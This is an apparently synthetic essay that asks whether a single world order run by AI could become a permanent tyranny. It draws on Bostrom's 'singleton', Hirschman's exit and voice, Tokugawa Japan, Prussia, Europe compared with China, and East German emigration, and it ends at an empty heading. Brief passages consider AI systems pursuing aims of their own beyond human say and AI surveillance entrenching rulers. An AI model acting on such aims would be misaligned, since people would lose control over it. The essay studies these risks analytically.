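# Would a Single AI World Order Be Permanent? Rival States, Emigration and Exile as Checks on Rulers

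## What is a singleton, and which checks on rulers come from outside?

A ruler's power can be limited from within the country, by courts, elections, disloyal officers and angry crowds, and by outside checks, which come from beyond its borders. A foreign army may invade, people may leave for a better-run country, exiles may print abroad what they could not print at home, and neighbours may live so much better that the ruler's subjects start to ask why. A government of the whole world would have no neighbours and so, it seems, no outside checks. Several writers have feared that if such a government became tyrannical, it might never fall. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) adds to this fear because AI systems might carry out the surveillance and policing needed to rule so many people.

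The comparison behind this fear goes back at least to the English historian Edward Gibbon (1776), who contrasted the Roman emperors with the kings of his own day in *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines*. Eighteenth-century Europe had many independent states with similar religion, language and manners. Gibbon argued that even a tyrant who met no resistance from his conscience or his people would feel "a gentle restraint" from the example of other rulers, the fear of censure, the advice of his allies and the dread of his enemies. Anyone he persecuted could cross a nearby border and find safety, a living, the freedom to complain and perhaps the means of revenge. But Rome's empire "filled the world", so once one man controlled it, his enemies had nowhere to go.

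Gibbon knew that Rome did not fill the world. But beyond the frontier a fugitive would find ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose language he did not speak, or dependent kings who would gladly hand him back to please the emperor. A border protects people only when somebody on the far side is willing to take them in and able to refuse the ruler who wants them back. Gibbon was also drawing a historian's contrast, and did not systematically compare tyrants in divided and united lands to see which were worse.

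### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, because one of them might grow into a rival.

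The definition doesn't depend on how the agency treats people. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone else to thwart. It also need not be an institution. Bostrom imagined a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can tell who is complying, the rest benefit from joining whether or not they believe in it, so the code can become universal. If it prescribes enough, the world then acts as one agent without a central government. A singleton may also contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and one run by a machine might be almost unnoticeable in daily life. Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems such as arms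 races.

An AI order is a singleton in which AI systems do most of the work of governing and enforcing. It could take at least three forms, depending on who sets its aims.

- AI systems pursue aims of their own, and people have no say in them. Bostrom's superintelligent machine is the nearest of his examples, though his is a friendly one.
- A small group of people, or one person, commands the AI systems. This is a world dictatorship in which software does the work that earlier dictators had to entrust to clerks, informers and soldiers.
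- States agree on certain rules and build AI systems to enforce them, with no state able to override the enforcement. The self-enforcing moral code comes closest to this, with machines doing the monitoring.

An agreement of that last sort would be a singleton only if it reached far enough. A pact that banned one weapon and let any member withdraw would be an ordinary treaty. Members of a singleton agreement might still keep their own laws, schools and police, and a person unhappy in one member country could perhaps move to another, whereas moving would change little under a dictator who commanded AI systems everywhere.

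### Four outside checks

The oldest outside check is military rivalry, the risk that another state will defeat or coerce the ruler's own. It can constrain a ruler even in peacetime. For example, a finance minister might talk the president out of building a new palace because the country next door has just ordered fighter jets and the air force needs the money.

Emigration is people leaving a country and taking their work, skills and taxes with them. For example, a nurse tired of unpaid overtime might take a hospital job across the border. A haven is a place outside the regime's control that takes in its opponents and lets them speak or organise. The editor of a banned newspaper might move to a foreign capital and keep publishing for readers at home.

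The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished immigrants, such as the nurse, from émigrés, such as the editor. Soon after moving, immigrants "couldn't care less" about the place they came from, while émigrés go on fighting it from abroad. A government short of hospital jobs may be glad to see the nurse leave but still fear the editor.

The remaining check is outside comparison, in which people judge their own government by what they know of life under others. It doesn't require anyone to move. For example, a family living near a border can watch the other country's television and notice what people there have in their kitchens.

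Gibbon's passage covers military rivalry, emigration and havens. It also covers comparison, but by the ruler, who measures himself against other kings. Bostrom listed processes that limit the damage when one state among many goes bad: competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. He wrote that none of these processes would operate in a bad singleton. He did not mention havens. Foreign technology is hard to count as a check, since it can help a badly run country survive as easily as it can unsettle the government.

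### Exit and voice

Most later writing on emigration and protest uses the vocabulary of Hirschman's book. People who are dissatisfied with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to choose voice. Emigration is exit and a demonstration in the capital is voice, while the editor in his rented rooms has used both.

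Economists had tended to trust exit because a firm that loses customers learns that something is wrong. Hirschman saw that exit can also do harm. The people who mind most about a decline are often the first to leave, and they are also the ones who would have organised the complaints. Those who stay mind less or are less able to make themselves heard, so protest weakens as the reasons for it grow. He found this pattern in Nigeria's railways and in public schools, where the loss of customers did not correct the service and "fatally weakened" voice, his term for protest. A dictator who lets his most determined critics emigrate may gain in the same way.

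One of Hirschman's examples applies to a world without borders. In Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, upper-class families adopted promising children from lower-class ones, and the country enjoyed two centuries of peace. Hirschman argued that a systematic policy of this kind would make upper-class rule more secure than a rigid separation of the classes. The children left their class but not their country, and this form of exit also weakens protest. A world government could do the same by promoting its ablest critics, without the loss of people and taxes that emigration causes.

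On the other hand, people who cannot leave may speak up more. Hirschman called the United States the "country of last resort". Immigrants had given up a lot to reach it and had no better place to go next, so once they could no longer suppress their disappointment, they pressed hard for the country to live up to its image. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), he applied the idea to owners of capital. Those in the largest and most powerful countries feel that they have nowhere else to take their money, so he expected them to put their effort into influencing opinion and policy, and to concede reforms where the system plainly needed them.

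By this reasoning, a world with no exit should see a lot of protest. But the immigrants and the capitalists were mostly free to speak. The senators in Gibbon's Rome also had no exit, and they flattered emperors they privately despised, because "to resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly." The theory of exit and voice leaves open whether closing the exits produces protest or silence, which depends on what the regime can do to people who protest.

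### Removal and restraint

An outside check may remove a ruler, as the Allied armies removed Hitler. It may also restrain a ruler who stays in power, because he fears removal or the loss of something he needs. Most early arguments for outside checks concern restraint. Montesquieu, as Hirschman recounts, put his hopes in the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without leaving a trace. Rulers could no longer profit from sudden seizures and so, Montesquieu thought, had to govern more wisely than they had intended. Adam Smith noted that a man whose wealth is in stock rather than land can move it away from a country that taxes him oppressively. The French statesman Turgot wrote in 1778 that the refuge America now offered would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened".

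These predictions were reasonable, but nobody had tested them. Hirschman pointed out that the same mobility can frustrate a government that wants to tax excessive privileges or spread the gains of growth more evenly. Governments that fear losing people can also respond in very different ways. In the 1950s both Ireland and East Germany were losing people at a rate that alarmed their governments. Ireland adopted a national plan in 1958 to develop its economy and keep people at home, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

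Restraint is also much harder to observe than removal, because an arrest that a nervous king decides against leaves no record. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, Gibbon wrote that "fear and shame" curbed the abuses of tyranny in the Europe of his time. He also gave a small example of shame. Louis XVI of France, a keen reader of English books, read a passage in Gibbon's history that seemed to liken him to two feeble late Roman emperors. He complained to a prince, who passed the complaint on. The king plainly minded what a foreigner wrote about him, but the story doesn't show whether he governed any differently because of it.

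A government's mildness is little evidence of outside checks. Gibbon thought the human race was happiest between the death of Domitian in AD 96 and the accession of Commodus in 180, when Rome had absolute rulers and its subjects had nowhere to flee. He attributed this to the characters of a few emperors, and added that happiness that depended on one man's character was never safe.

Rome also shows that a tyrant can fall without any outside check while the tyranny continues under the next ruler. Members of their own households killed Caligula and Domitian, with no foreign help. After Caligula's murder the Senate tried for forty-eight hours to restore the republic, then found that the emperor's guards had already chosen Claudius. In Gibbon's account, the conspirators attacked the tyrant but left the emperor's authority alone. This distinction matters because a claim that some order would be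 permanent is about the office, which can outlast any one ruler.

### The argument from outside checks

Together, these ideas suggest that a tyrannical singleton could be permanent, because outside checks ended or softened past tyrannies and a singleton has none. People have made versions of this argument without reference to AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has published a case against world government, arguing that people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet" and that it might degenerate into totalitarianism, in which a regime tries to control nearly all of public and private life. The economist Bryan Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could help bring about a totalitarian one.

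The historical premise that outside checks ended or softened past tyrannies can be disputed case by case. If a regime fell mainly because its economy failed or its leaders quarrelled, a world government could fall for the same reasons, and its lack of neighbours would matter less than the argument implies.

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent every external threat to its supremacy, so it has no military rival. It is much less clear from the definition whether emigration, havens and comparison with other societies could still check its rulers. A singleton could contain territories with different laws, and people could move between them and know how others lived. A tyrannical singleton would have reasons to prevent this, and whether it could would depend on its powers of surveillance and enforcement.

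Having no outside world would not be enough to make a singleton permanent, because ambitious generals, disappointed heirs or palace servants could still try to overthrow or kill its ruler. Bostrom wrote only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed far enough for it to stop challenges from within.

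## How does competition with other states change the way rulers govern?

Military rivalry has the longest record of the four outside checks, and writers have claimed the most for it. Many hold that a ruler who might lose a war governs better than one who can't. The best-known modern version of this idea comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that war drove the growth of the European state because kings built up their governments to pay for armies.

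### From a rival's gain to a ruler's reform

Suppose a neighbouring king buys better cannon. A ruler who ignores this may lose a province or his throne. To match the cannon he needs money, so he needs officials who can find out what people own and tax it. He also has to learn how to make and use the guns, perhaps by sending students abroad or hiring a foreign expert. An officer who inherited his post may use the new weapons badly, so the ruler has a reason to promote people who understand them. The merchants and landowners who pay the taxes can ask for something in return, such as a say in how he spends the money or a promise that he won't seize their property.

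Any of these steps can fail. The ruler may not notice what his neighbour is doing, or may find a stronger ally to protect him. He may also fear his own generals more than the enemy's, since a capable general is better able to overthrow him. Stalin's police shot or jailed thousands of Red Army officers in 1937 and 1938, when Stalin had good reason to expect a war with Germany.

Unlike bargaining, raising revenue, copying foreign weapons and promoting talent don't require a ruler to give anybody a say in government. Rivalry may therefore make a state much more competent without making it treat its people any better.

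### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, had almost no foreign rivals for two centuries and then suddenly had several. In the 1630s they forbade their subjects to go abroad, or to come home if they had already left, on pain of death. Dutch traders had to live on a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Chinese merchants also traded in the city, and a little more trade passed through Korea and the Ryukyu Islands.

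Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades the warlords fighting each other there were making them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa victory there was nobody left to fight, and the new government, the shogunate, restricted the making of guns. Farmers still kept a great many to drive off boar and deer, so it is an exaggeration to say, as people sometimes do, that Japan gave up the gun. But the warriors stopped trying to improve their guns, and a samurai in 1850 might have carried a matchlock much like the one his ancestors used in 1600.

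The lack of foreign rivals did not obviously make the shoguns govern badly. The country was at peace, and its cities grew. *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run* (Dincecco and Wang 2018) cites research finding that Tokugawa Japan collected more tax and provided more public goods than China did under its last dynasty, the Qing. Both countries had a central government, but Japan was much smaller and so easier to administer. Japan also had rivalry inside its borders. Some 260 lords ruled domains with their own soldiers and taxes, and the shoguns made them leave their families in the capital as hostages.

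The shogunate followed events abroad, partly through reports it required from the Dutch. In 1825 it ordered coastal officials to fire on foreign ships, but it relaxed the order in 1842 after learning how badly Britain was beating China in the Opium War. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived near the capital with four warships and a letter asking for relations between the two countries. He returned the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty.

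The shogunate's response followed these steps closely. The chief minister, Abe Masahiro, asked all the lords for their advice, which shoguns did not normally do on foreign affairs. The government lifted its ban on building large ships, brought in Dutch instructors to train naval officers and opened a school for the study of Western books. But asking for advice also showed the lords that the government was frightened. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, came under fire from Western warships in 1863 and 1864, bought modern rifles, and led the revolt that overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

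The new government, ruling in the name of the Meiji emperor, abolished the domains in 1871. By 1873 it had introduced compulsory schooling, conscription and a money tax on land, and had sent several of its leading members on a long tour of America and Europe. Ordinary people gained some freedom to choose their work and home, but many rioted against conscription and the new tax. The government also ended the samurai's stipends, and in 1877 the conscript army put down a samurai rebellion. The constitution of 1889 created an elected lower house, for which about one person in a hundred could vote.

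Foreign pressure can't be the whole explanation. Famine and debt had weakened the shogunate before Perry came, and it was Japanese lords who overthrew it. Western powers defeated the Qing in 1842 and 1860, doing far more harm than Perry did to Japan. The Qing built arsenals and bought ships, but kept their old examination system for officials until 1905.

### Prussia after 1806

In Prussia, unlike Japan, the dynasty that lost the war also carried out the reforms. Napoleon broke the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt on a single day in October 1806, and King Frederick William III lost about half of his territory and people in the peace of 1807. His ministers used the emergency to push through changes that landowners and officers had resisted. An edict of October 1807 provided for the end of hereditary serfdom and let people buy land and choose an occupation regardless of birth. In 1808 the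 towns gained elected councils, and the army began to select officers by education and, in wartime, bravery. In 1813 Prussia joined the coalition that defeated Napoleon.

In May 1815, after Napoleon had escaped from exile and retaken France, King Frederick William also promised Prussia a national representative body and a written constitution. Napoleon was defeated at Waterloo less than four weeks later, and the king never kept his promise. Prussia got its first constitution only after the revolution of 1848. The army kept most of what it had gained from the reforms, but the king abandoned the concession that would have limited his own power when he no longer needed to make it.

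### Divided Europe, unified China and Rome

Comparing two countries can't settle much, so scholars have looked at more cases. Gibbon compared the divided Europe of his day with Rome, and modern writers add China, which a single government ruled for much of its history. The historian Walter Scheidel makes the boldest case in *Escape from Rome*. He writes that Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, whereas no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. He examines seven occasions, from the sixth century to Napoleon, when someone might have rebuilt such an empire, and concludes that no small change in events would have let them succeed. He considers this lack of an empire the most important precondition for the Industrial Revolution.

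Scheidel's argument is mainly about wealth, but it also concerns politics. In a Stanford News interview, *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, he said that imperial monopolies brought peace but tended to stifle experiment and dissent. When Rome's control ended, kings, nobles, churchmen and merchants had to fight and bargain with one another. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, competition also lowered tolls because traders could choose another route.

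Some of this bargaining came from weakness at home. Rulers in western Europe had to negotiate with their nobles because the Roman land tax had gradually disappeared and they could not tax on their own (Koyama 2021, *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*). Over time these negotiations made the rulers' power more secure, with fewer revolts, coups and assassinations. Chinese emperors became more secure at about the same time without parliaments, apparently because polygamy gave them a reliable supply of heirs.

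Koyama's figures also show how much a state's military effort can fall once it has beaten its rivals. In 225 BC, when Carthage was still a threat, the Roman Republic had about 5.3 percent of its population under arms. Under the emperor Trajan, around AD 100, only 0.6 percent was. Rivalry had hardly made the Republic a restrained neighbour, though. Koyama compares it to a criminal gang that compensated its victims by enrolling them in its next crimes, and it was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BC.

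Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that the direction of attack helps explain why China repeatedly reunited and Europe did not. China's main threat came from one side, the grassland to the north, whose horsemen could raid farmland and then retreat where no army could follow. A small state on that frontier could not afford the defence alone, but an empire could spread the cost over provinces far from the fighting. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, which a single distant capital was badly placed to handle.

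They tested this on 203 decades of Chinese history. One extra nomadic attack in a decade was associated with a 1.2-point lower chance that China was united in that decade and a 1.96-point higher chance in the next. The net gain of 0.76 points accumulated over time because a united China tended to stay united. In their equation, the share of unity that does not carry over from earlier decades is 1 − 0.906 + 0.283 − 0.256 = 0.121, and 0.0076 divided by 0.121 gives a long-run increase of 6.3 percentage points. A method that allowed unity and attacks to influence each other gave 8.3 points. China suffered about 2.5 such attacks a decade, so the effect is large if it is real. The three economists acknowledge that culture, terrain and institutions also mattered. They could not repeat the test for Europe because counts of its states exist only by century.

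If Ko and colleagues are right, an outside enemy helped to create the vast empire whose rulers faced so few outside checks. Their tax figures also cast some doubt on the view that rivalry is good for subjects. The table gives the revenue per head they report, in grams of silver.

| | 1700 | 1750 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 210.6 | 189.4 | 228.2 |
| England | 91.9 | 109.1 | 172.3 |
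| France | 43.5 | 48.7 | 77.6 |
| European average | 52.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| China | 10.4 | 11.8 | 9.2 |

In 1750 the average tax was 27 percent of the cost of bare survival in Europe and 6 percent in China. Unity also spared China wasteful wars between neighbouring states, and its population grew faster in peacetime. When the empire broke down, however, nothing limited the damage. Before 1750 China had five wars that each killed more than five million people, while Europe had two.

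Dincecco and Wang instead read the high European taxes as a sign that taxpayers had won some control over the spending. They point out that China and Europe fought about equally often, but between 1000 and 1799 Europe had on average nearly 85 sovereign states and China had 1.5. Most European conflicts were therefore between states, while more than 65 percent of Chinese conflicts were rebellions and civil wars.

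The model is a game between a ruler who needs tax and the elites who can pay it. The ruler may take the money by force or bargain for it. The elites may accept this, move abroad, or demand a political freedom in return, which takes time and effort. If the ruler refuses, they again choose whether to leave or stay, and the ruler benefits only if they stay. In a continent of small states, moving is worthwhile, and a ruler with enemies on several sides badly needs loyal subjects. She grants the freedom if their loyalty is worth more to her than the power she gives up. In a huge empire, moving is not worthwhile, so elites cannot credibly threaten to leave and have little reason to make demands.

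During the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, for example, the Qing ran out of money to fight the rebels and asked the local gentry for help. This gave the gentry leverage over the emperor, which they used to seek government jobs. In return for their money, the government enlarged their districts' school quotas, which gave their sons a better chance of entering the civil service.

### Disputes over the comparison

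Other divided regions did not develop as Europe did, which is evidence against this theory. *Why Didn’t China Give Birth to Democracy?*, an essay on the history blog The Scholar's Stage, gives the examples of China before its unification in 221 BC, Japan during its civil wars, and India after the Mughal empire broke up. All had competing states and elites who could move between them, but none developed Western-style parliaments. The Chinese case is even worse for the theory, because Qin, the state that won, controlled its elites more tightly than any later dynasty. Some historians have called it totalitarian.

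The essay also questions whether Chinese elites were so helpless. Disgraced officials and whole clans fled to the hinterland, beyond the reach of a weak government. The civil service often worked to limit the emperor, whose own men were the palace eunuchs. The essay suggests treating the civil service as a kind of representative body, which would mean that the gentry during the Taiping Rebellion were gaining a larger share of power in exchange for their support. But the emperor could dismiss officials who obstructed his orders, and they had no power to refuse him taxes, as some assemblies do.

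Dincecco and Wang found that war had different effects elsewhere. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, land was plentiful and people could easily move away from a ruler, which gave elites some influence. But because people were scarcer than land, armies fought to capture slaves, which may have led to lasting conflict. In eastern Europe, lords restricted movement after the Black Death, and representative government did less well than in the west, even though eastern rulers had plenty of enemies. This fits the idea that the ability to leave matters as much as war does.

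Other scholars doubt that Europe is a good guide to how states develop elsewhere. Wang (2019) wrote in *China's State Development in Comparative Historical Perspective* that western Europe may be an outlier whose political path was an accident. Jacobin's review *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) praises Scheidel's scholarship but finds his argument unconvincing. It notes that historians have many rival explanations for Western dominance, including the rise of capitalist farming. Comparing one divided continent with one united country can't separate these causes, because Europe and China differed in many other ways.

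### Orwell on war and reality

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) gives a different reason to value rivalry. Its hero reads a forbidden book about the three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, that share out most of the world. The book argues that in earlier ages, fear of defeat kept governments in touch with facts. A priest or politician could believe what he liked, but an engineer designing a gun had to get his sums right. According to the book, "While wars could be won or lost, no ruling class could be completely irresponsible."

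In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the three superstates are too evenly matched to conquer one another, so their endless war no longer forces their rulers to face facts. The rulers must keep enough people from starving and must not fall behind in weapons, but otherwise they can "twist reality into whatever shape they choose." The war also helps them because it uses up goods that might make people comfortable and keeps everyone afraid. Oceania's Party still wants to conquer the whole earth, though doing so would deprive it of the enemies it benefits from having.

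Orwell also noticed that rulers can confine the discipline to a few subjects. In Oceania the old scientific habits survive only in weapons research and police work, while horses still pull the ploughs. Something like this happened in the Soviet Union. In 1948 Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology suffered for years. In 1949 officials planned a similar campaign against modern physics but dropped it, by some accounts because physicists warned that they could not build an atomic bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics.

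On Econlib, Bryan Caplan called Orwell's argument overstated but insightful. He doubted that fanatical governments in the middle of a nuclear war would all decide to stop, as the superstates do in the novel, because the first leader to suggest it would look like a traitor. But he thought that nuclear weapons now have the same effect as Orwell's stalemate. Nobody invades a nuclear power, so North Korea's many enemies do little to restrain the Kim family, which can ignore world opinion of its rule however far the country falls behind.

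### Hostility that strengthens dictators

Foreign enemies may even help a dictatorship to last. Levitsky and Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* identifies twenty autocracies since 1900 that came to power through violent social revolution, including those in Russia, China, Cuba and Iran. Of these, 71 percent lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies. In any given year, a surviving revolutionary regime was barely a fifth as likely to fall as other autocracies. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for economic growth, level of development, oil wealth and type of regime.

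*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) argues that revolutionary governments tend to last because of the reaction they provoke. A government that seizes property and tries to spread its revolution soon has enemies at home and abroad, and often a war. If it survives, the war leaves it with leaders who stick together, an army and police it can trust, and no rival organisations, because it has destroyed them. Defeat in the First World War had helped to topple the tsar, but in 1941 the Soviet government survived losses that Stalin himself thought would have brought down any other. The arms race may later have weakened it.

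Foreign armies overthrew some revolutionary regimes, including those in Hungary in 1919, Cambodia in 1979 and Afghanistan in 2001, so the cohesive ones are partly those that were strong enough to survive. The effect of war is also hard to separate from that of the revolution, which had already destroyed the old army and elite. With only twenty cases, statistics can't do much to resolve either problem. But the cases do count against any simple belief that an external threat makes a dictator more cautious or easier to remove.

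Rulers can also use armies and police raised against foreigners to control their own people. China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) set up more than 500 garrisons of soldier-farmers, at first to defend the border. The government later put garrisons throughout the interior to keep order, and Dincecco and Wang report that it chose areas with a history of rebellion. Districts that had more garrisons then have more government offices today. The German historian Otto Hintze made a similar point about Europe a century ago. England, as an island, could rely on its navy, which is of little use for controlling a population, while states with land frontiers needed standing armies that kings could turn on their subjects.

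### When rivalry restrains a ruler and when it hardens him

The effect of competition depends largely on who controls what the ruler needs. A king who must borrow from merchants has to keep their trust, because they can hide their money or take it elsewhere. A ruler who lives on oil sales, or on dues from peasants tied to the land, can buy weapons without anyone's consent. When a ruler does have to bargain, the people he bargains with may want him to be harsher to everyone else. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) finds this pattern under economic pressure from abroad. About half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening up their economies. Where party officials and officers were strong enough to threaten the dictator, he cracked down on the opposition to reassure them that they would keep their positions despite reform. Kaire's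 cases concern trade and investment, but a ruler who needs his generals for a war has the same reason to please them.

How rulers respond to an enemy also depends on what the enemy wants. Napoleon took half of Prussia but left King Frederick William on his throne, so the king could risk giving up a little power to win the land back. The rulers of revolutionary Russia and Iran believed that their enemies meant to destroy them, and any opponent at home could look like an ally of the invader. Rulers in that position have good reason to arrest critics before they attempt reform.

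The danger from other states must be real enough that a badly run state could be defeated, and it must last. Nuclear weapons, a powerful protector or victory can remove it, and victory freed the Prussian king from his promise. Too much danger can also threaten liberty, as it did in eighteenth-century Poland. Polish nobles elected their kings and had a parliament in which a single member could block any law, including a tax to pay for a larger army. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria, all absolute monarchies, divided the whole country among themselves.

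## When does emigration weaken a regime, and when does it help it survive?

Rulers in early modern Europe had to bargain with merchants and nobles partly because these groups could move their money abroad. Most people who leave modern dictatorships have much less money, but there are many of them. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) estimates that about 125 million of the world's 270 million migrants in 2019 came from autocracies. Most had left legally, with their governments' permission.

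A government has good reasons to refuse to let people leave. When a doctor emigrates, the government loses her taxes and the money it spent on her training, and her patients have to find another doctor. Syria has made engineers work for the state for five years before they may leave. Heavy emigration is also embarrassing, because queues outside foreign embassies suggest that people are unhappy with life at home.

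But emigration can also help a dictator. Emigrants send money to their relatives, which brings in foreign currency and eases poverty that people might blame on the government. The state no longer has to look after pensioners who leave. People who want to overthrow the government can't easily organise a strike from another country. The money from emigrants also carries some risk for the dictator, since a family that lives on it has less to fear from losing a state job.

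### East Germany before and after the Wall

East Germany, the communist state founded in 1949 in the Soviet occupation zone, tried several policies on emigration in its forty years. At first it let people leave, hoping to get rid of what it called "fascist remnants". By 1961 about 2.7 million people had left, roughly 15 percent of the 1949 population, and the young and well educated were the most likely to go.

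This flight led to at least one concession. About 120,000 people left in the first four months of 1953, and in June the Soviet leadership, alarmed by the numbers, ordered the East German government to ease its pressure on farmers and small businesses. But the government kept a recent increase in factory work quotas. Workers went on strike, and Soviet tanks put down the uprising.

East Germany built the Berlin Wall in August 1961. From 1962 to 1988 it let out an average of 25,000 people a year, about a ninth of the yearly average who had left before the Wall. Legal emigrants outnumbered illegal ones by more than five to one. Courts harshly punished people who tried to leave without permission, and even some who asked for it. East Germany imprisoned about 110,000 people for political crimes between 1960 and 1989, and 40 to 75 percent of them faced charges that included trying to emigrate.

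### Choosing who could leave

In the 1970s the government began using emigration to get rid of its opponents. In 1976 the interior minister said privately that people with a "hostile, negative attitude" who kept asking to leave should be allowed to. Under a 1977 order, officials had to consider whether an applicant's motives were genuine, whether punishment had changed his mind, and how other people would react if he went. Applying to leave was technically illegal until 1983.

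Officials usually began by trying to talk applicants out of leaving, sometimes by offering a better flat or job. One family withdrew its application as soon as it had a new home. People who persisted might lose their jobs or go to prison. West Germany paid for the release of some emigrants, mostly political prisoners, and usually sent the money through the churches. Erich Mielke, who headed the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, saw no point in keeping such prisoners and complained that "they are eating our food!" Michel and colleagues cite an estimate that these paid releases made up about 5 percent of legal departures, which would be roughly 34,000 people.

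Michel and colleagues studied a random sample of 540 of the 27,856 applicants' files in an East Berlin archive to find out how the government chose whom to let leave. They classed applicants as active opponents if they had, for example, joined a dissident group, protested, contacted Western journalists or left the party for political reasons. The government approved 29 percent of all first applications. After allowing for age, sex, occupation and some other differences, active opponents were about 12 percentage points more likely to be approved than other applicants. The gap was nearly three times as large among people applying for at least the fourth time. Applicants over sixty had a better than 60 percent chance of approval, compared with about one in four for younger people, and professionals were less than half as likely to be approved as people without a job.

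The police were also about 15 percentage points more likely to respond to active opponents' applications by watching or imprisoning them. A government that just let its critics go would encourage everyone who wanted to leave to become a critic. Punishing applicants first showed the government who was determined. Opponents who got out had waited 2.7 years on average.

The sample covers only people in one city who had applied. The police may also have found more opposition among people they were already thinking of releasing. The researchers tried to account for this by controlling for the length of each file, a rough measure of how closely the police had looked.

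The policy was hard to contain. In 1976 the government expelled the singer Wolf Biermann, and a wave of artists and intellectuals then applied to leave. In 1984 it let out tens of thousands of people, many of them opponents. Some dissident groups lost so many members that they could do nothing for a time. But the number of applications quadrupled, so the government cut back approvals and began a press campaign against emigration.

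### Gehlbach's model of rulers and exit

In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach (2006) used game theory to work out when a ruler would want to stop people from leaving. In his model, the government and its citizens divide a benefit worth 1. If the citizens leave, they get *q*<sub>C</sub> and the government gets *q*<sub>L</sub>, which add up to less than 1. Some division of the benefit therefore always leaves both sides better off than if the citizens left.

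The citizens first decide whether to organise, at a cost *w*. If they don't, the government offers them just enough to keep them, *q*<sub>C</sub>. If they do, the two sides split the gain from avoiding exit equally, and the citizens get (1 + *q*<sub>C</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>)/2. Organising is worthwhile if *w* < (1 − *q*<sub>C</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>)/2, the difference between these two amounts. The table applies this condition to three invented cases.

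| Case | *q*<sub>C</sub> | *q*<sub>L</sub> | Citizens' share if unorganised | Citizens' share if organised, before cost | Gain from organising, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is hard | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Leaving is easier | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Leaving is hard, and the government suffers more from it | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose citizens lose 0.25 by organising. With the border closed, they organise and the government keeps 0.5. With the border open, they don't organise and the government keeps 0.6, so it gains by opening the border. Now suppose the police are stronger and citizens lose 0.35 by organising. They don't organise in either case, and the government keeps 0.8 with the border closed but only 0.6 with it open. A government always gains by making protest harder, but it gains by closing the border only if this doesn't provoke too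 much protest.

In the third case, the government suffers more if people leave, but this does not help unorganised citizens. They still get only 0.2, because the government has to offer them no more than they would get by leaving.

Gehlbach's model assumes that all citizens are alike and that everybody knows what everybody else wants. The government in the model therefore always offers citizens just enough to stay, and nobody leaves. Real citizens differ, and East Germany used those differences to keep its engineers and let its dissidents go. Gehlbach acknowledged this limitation and suggested extending the model to address it.

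### The revolution of 1989

In May 1989 Hungary's reforming communist government began to take down the fence on the Austrian border. In September it let East Germans cross, and tens of thousands did. Others took refuge in the West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw. East Germany agreed to let the people in the Prague embassy go West, but only on trains that passed through East Germany. In early October, crowds hoping to board the trains fought the police at Dresden station.

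People in Leipzig had for years met on Mondays at the Church of St Nicholas to pray for peace. By early September, some of those gathering outside were chanting "We want out", while others answered "We're staying here". A West Berlin newspaper reported that the two groups marched separately. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) reports that activists later told him the second chant could mean "we're staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us". In October, demonstrators trapped by the police also shouted "We want out", meaning out of the trap.

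About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, and the police did not attack them. By the end of the month the crowds were several times larger. On 9 November the government announced easier travel. It still intended to make people apply for passports, but crowds went straight to the Wall. Officers at one crossing received orders to pick out the "more aggressive" people and let them through with a stamp that would bar their return. This continued the old policy of getting rid of troublemakers, but it failed within hours.

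More than 340,000 people moved from East to West Germany in 1989. The East German government began talks with the opposition on 7 December. As people kept leaving, the two sides brought the first free election forward from May to March 1990, and voters chose parties that promised rapid unification with West Germany.

### Why Hirschman changed his mind

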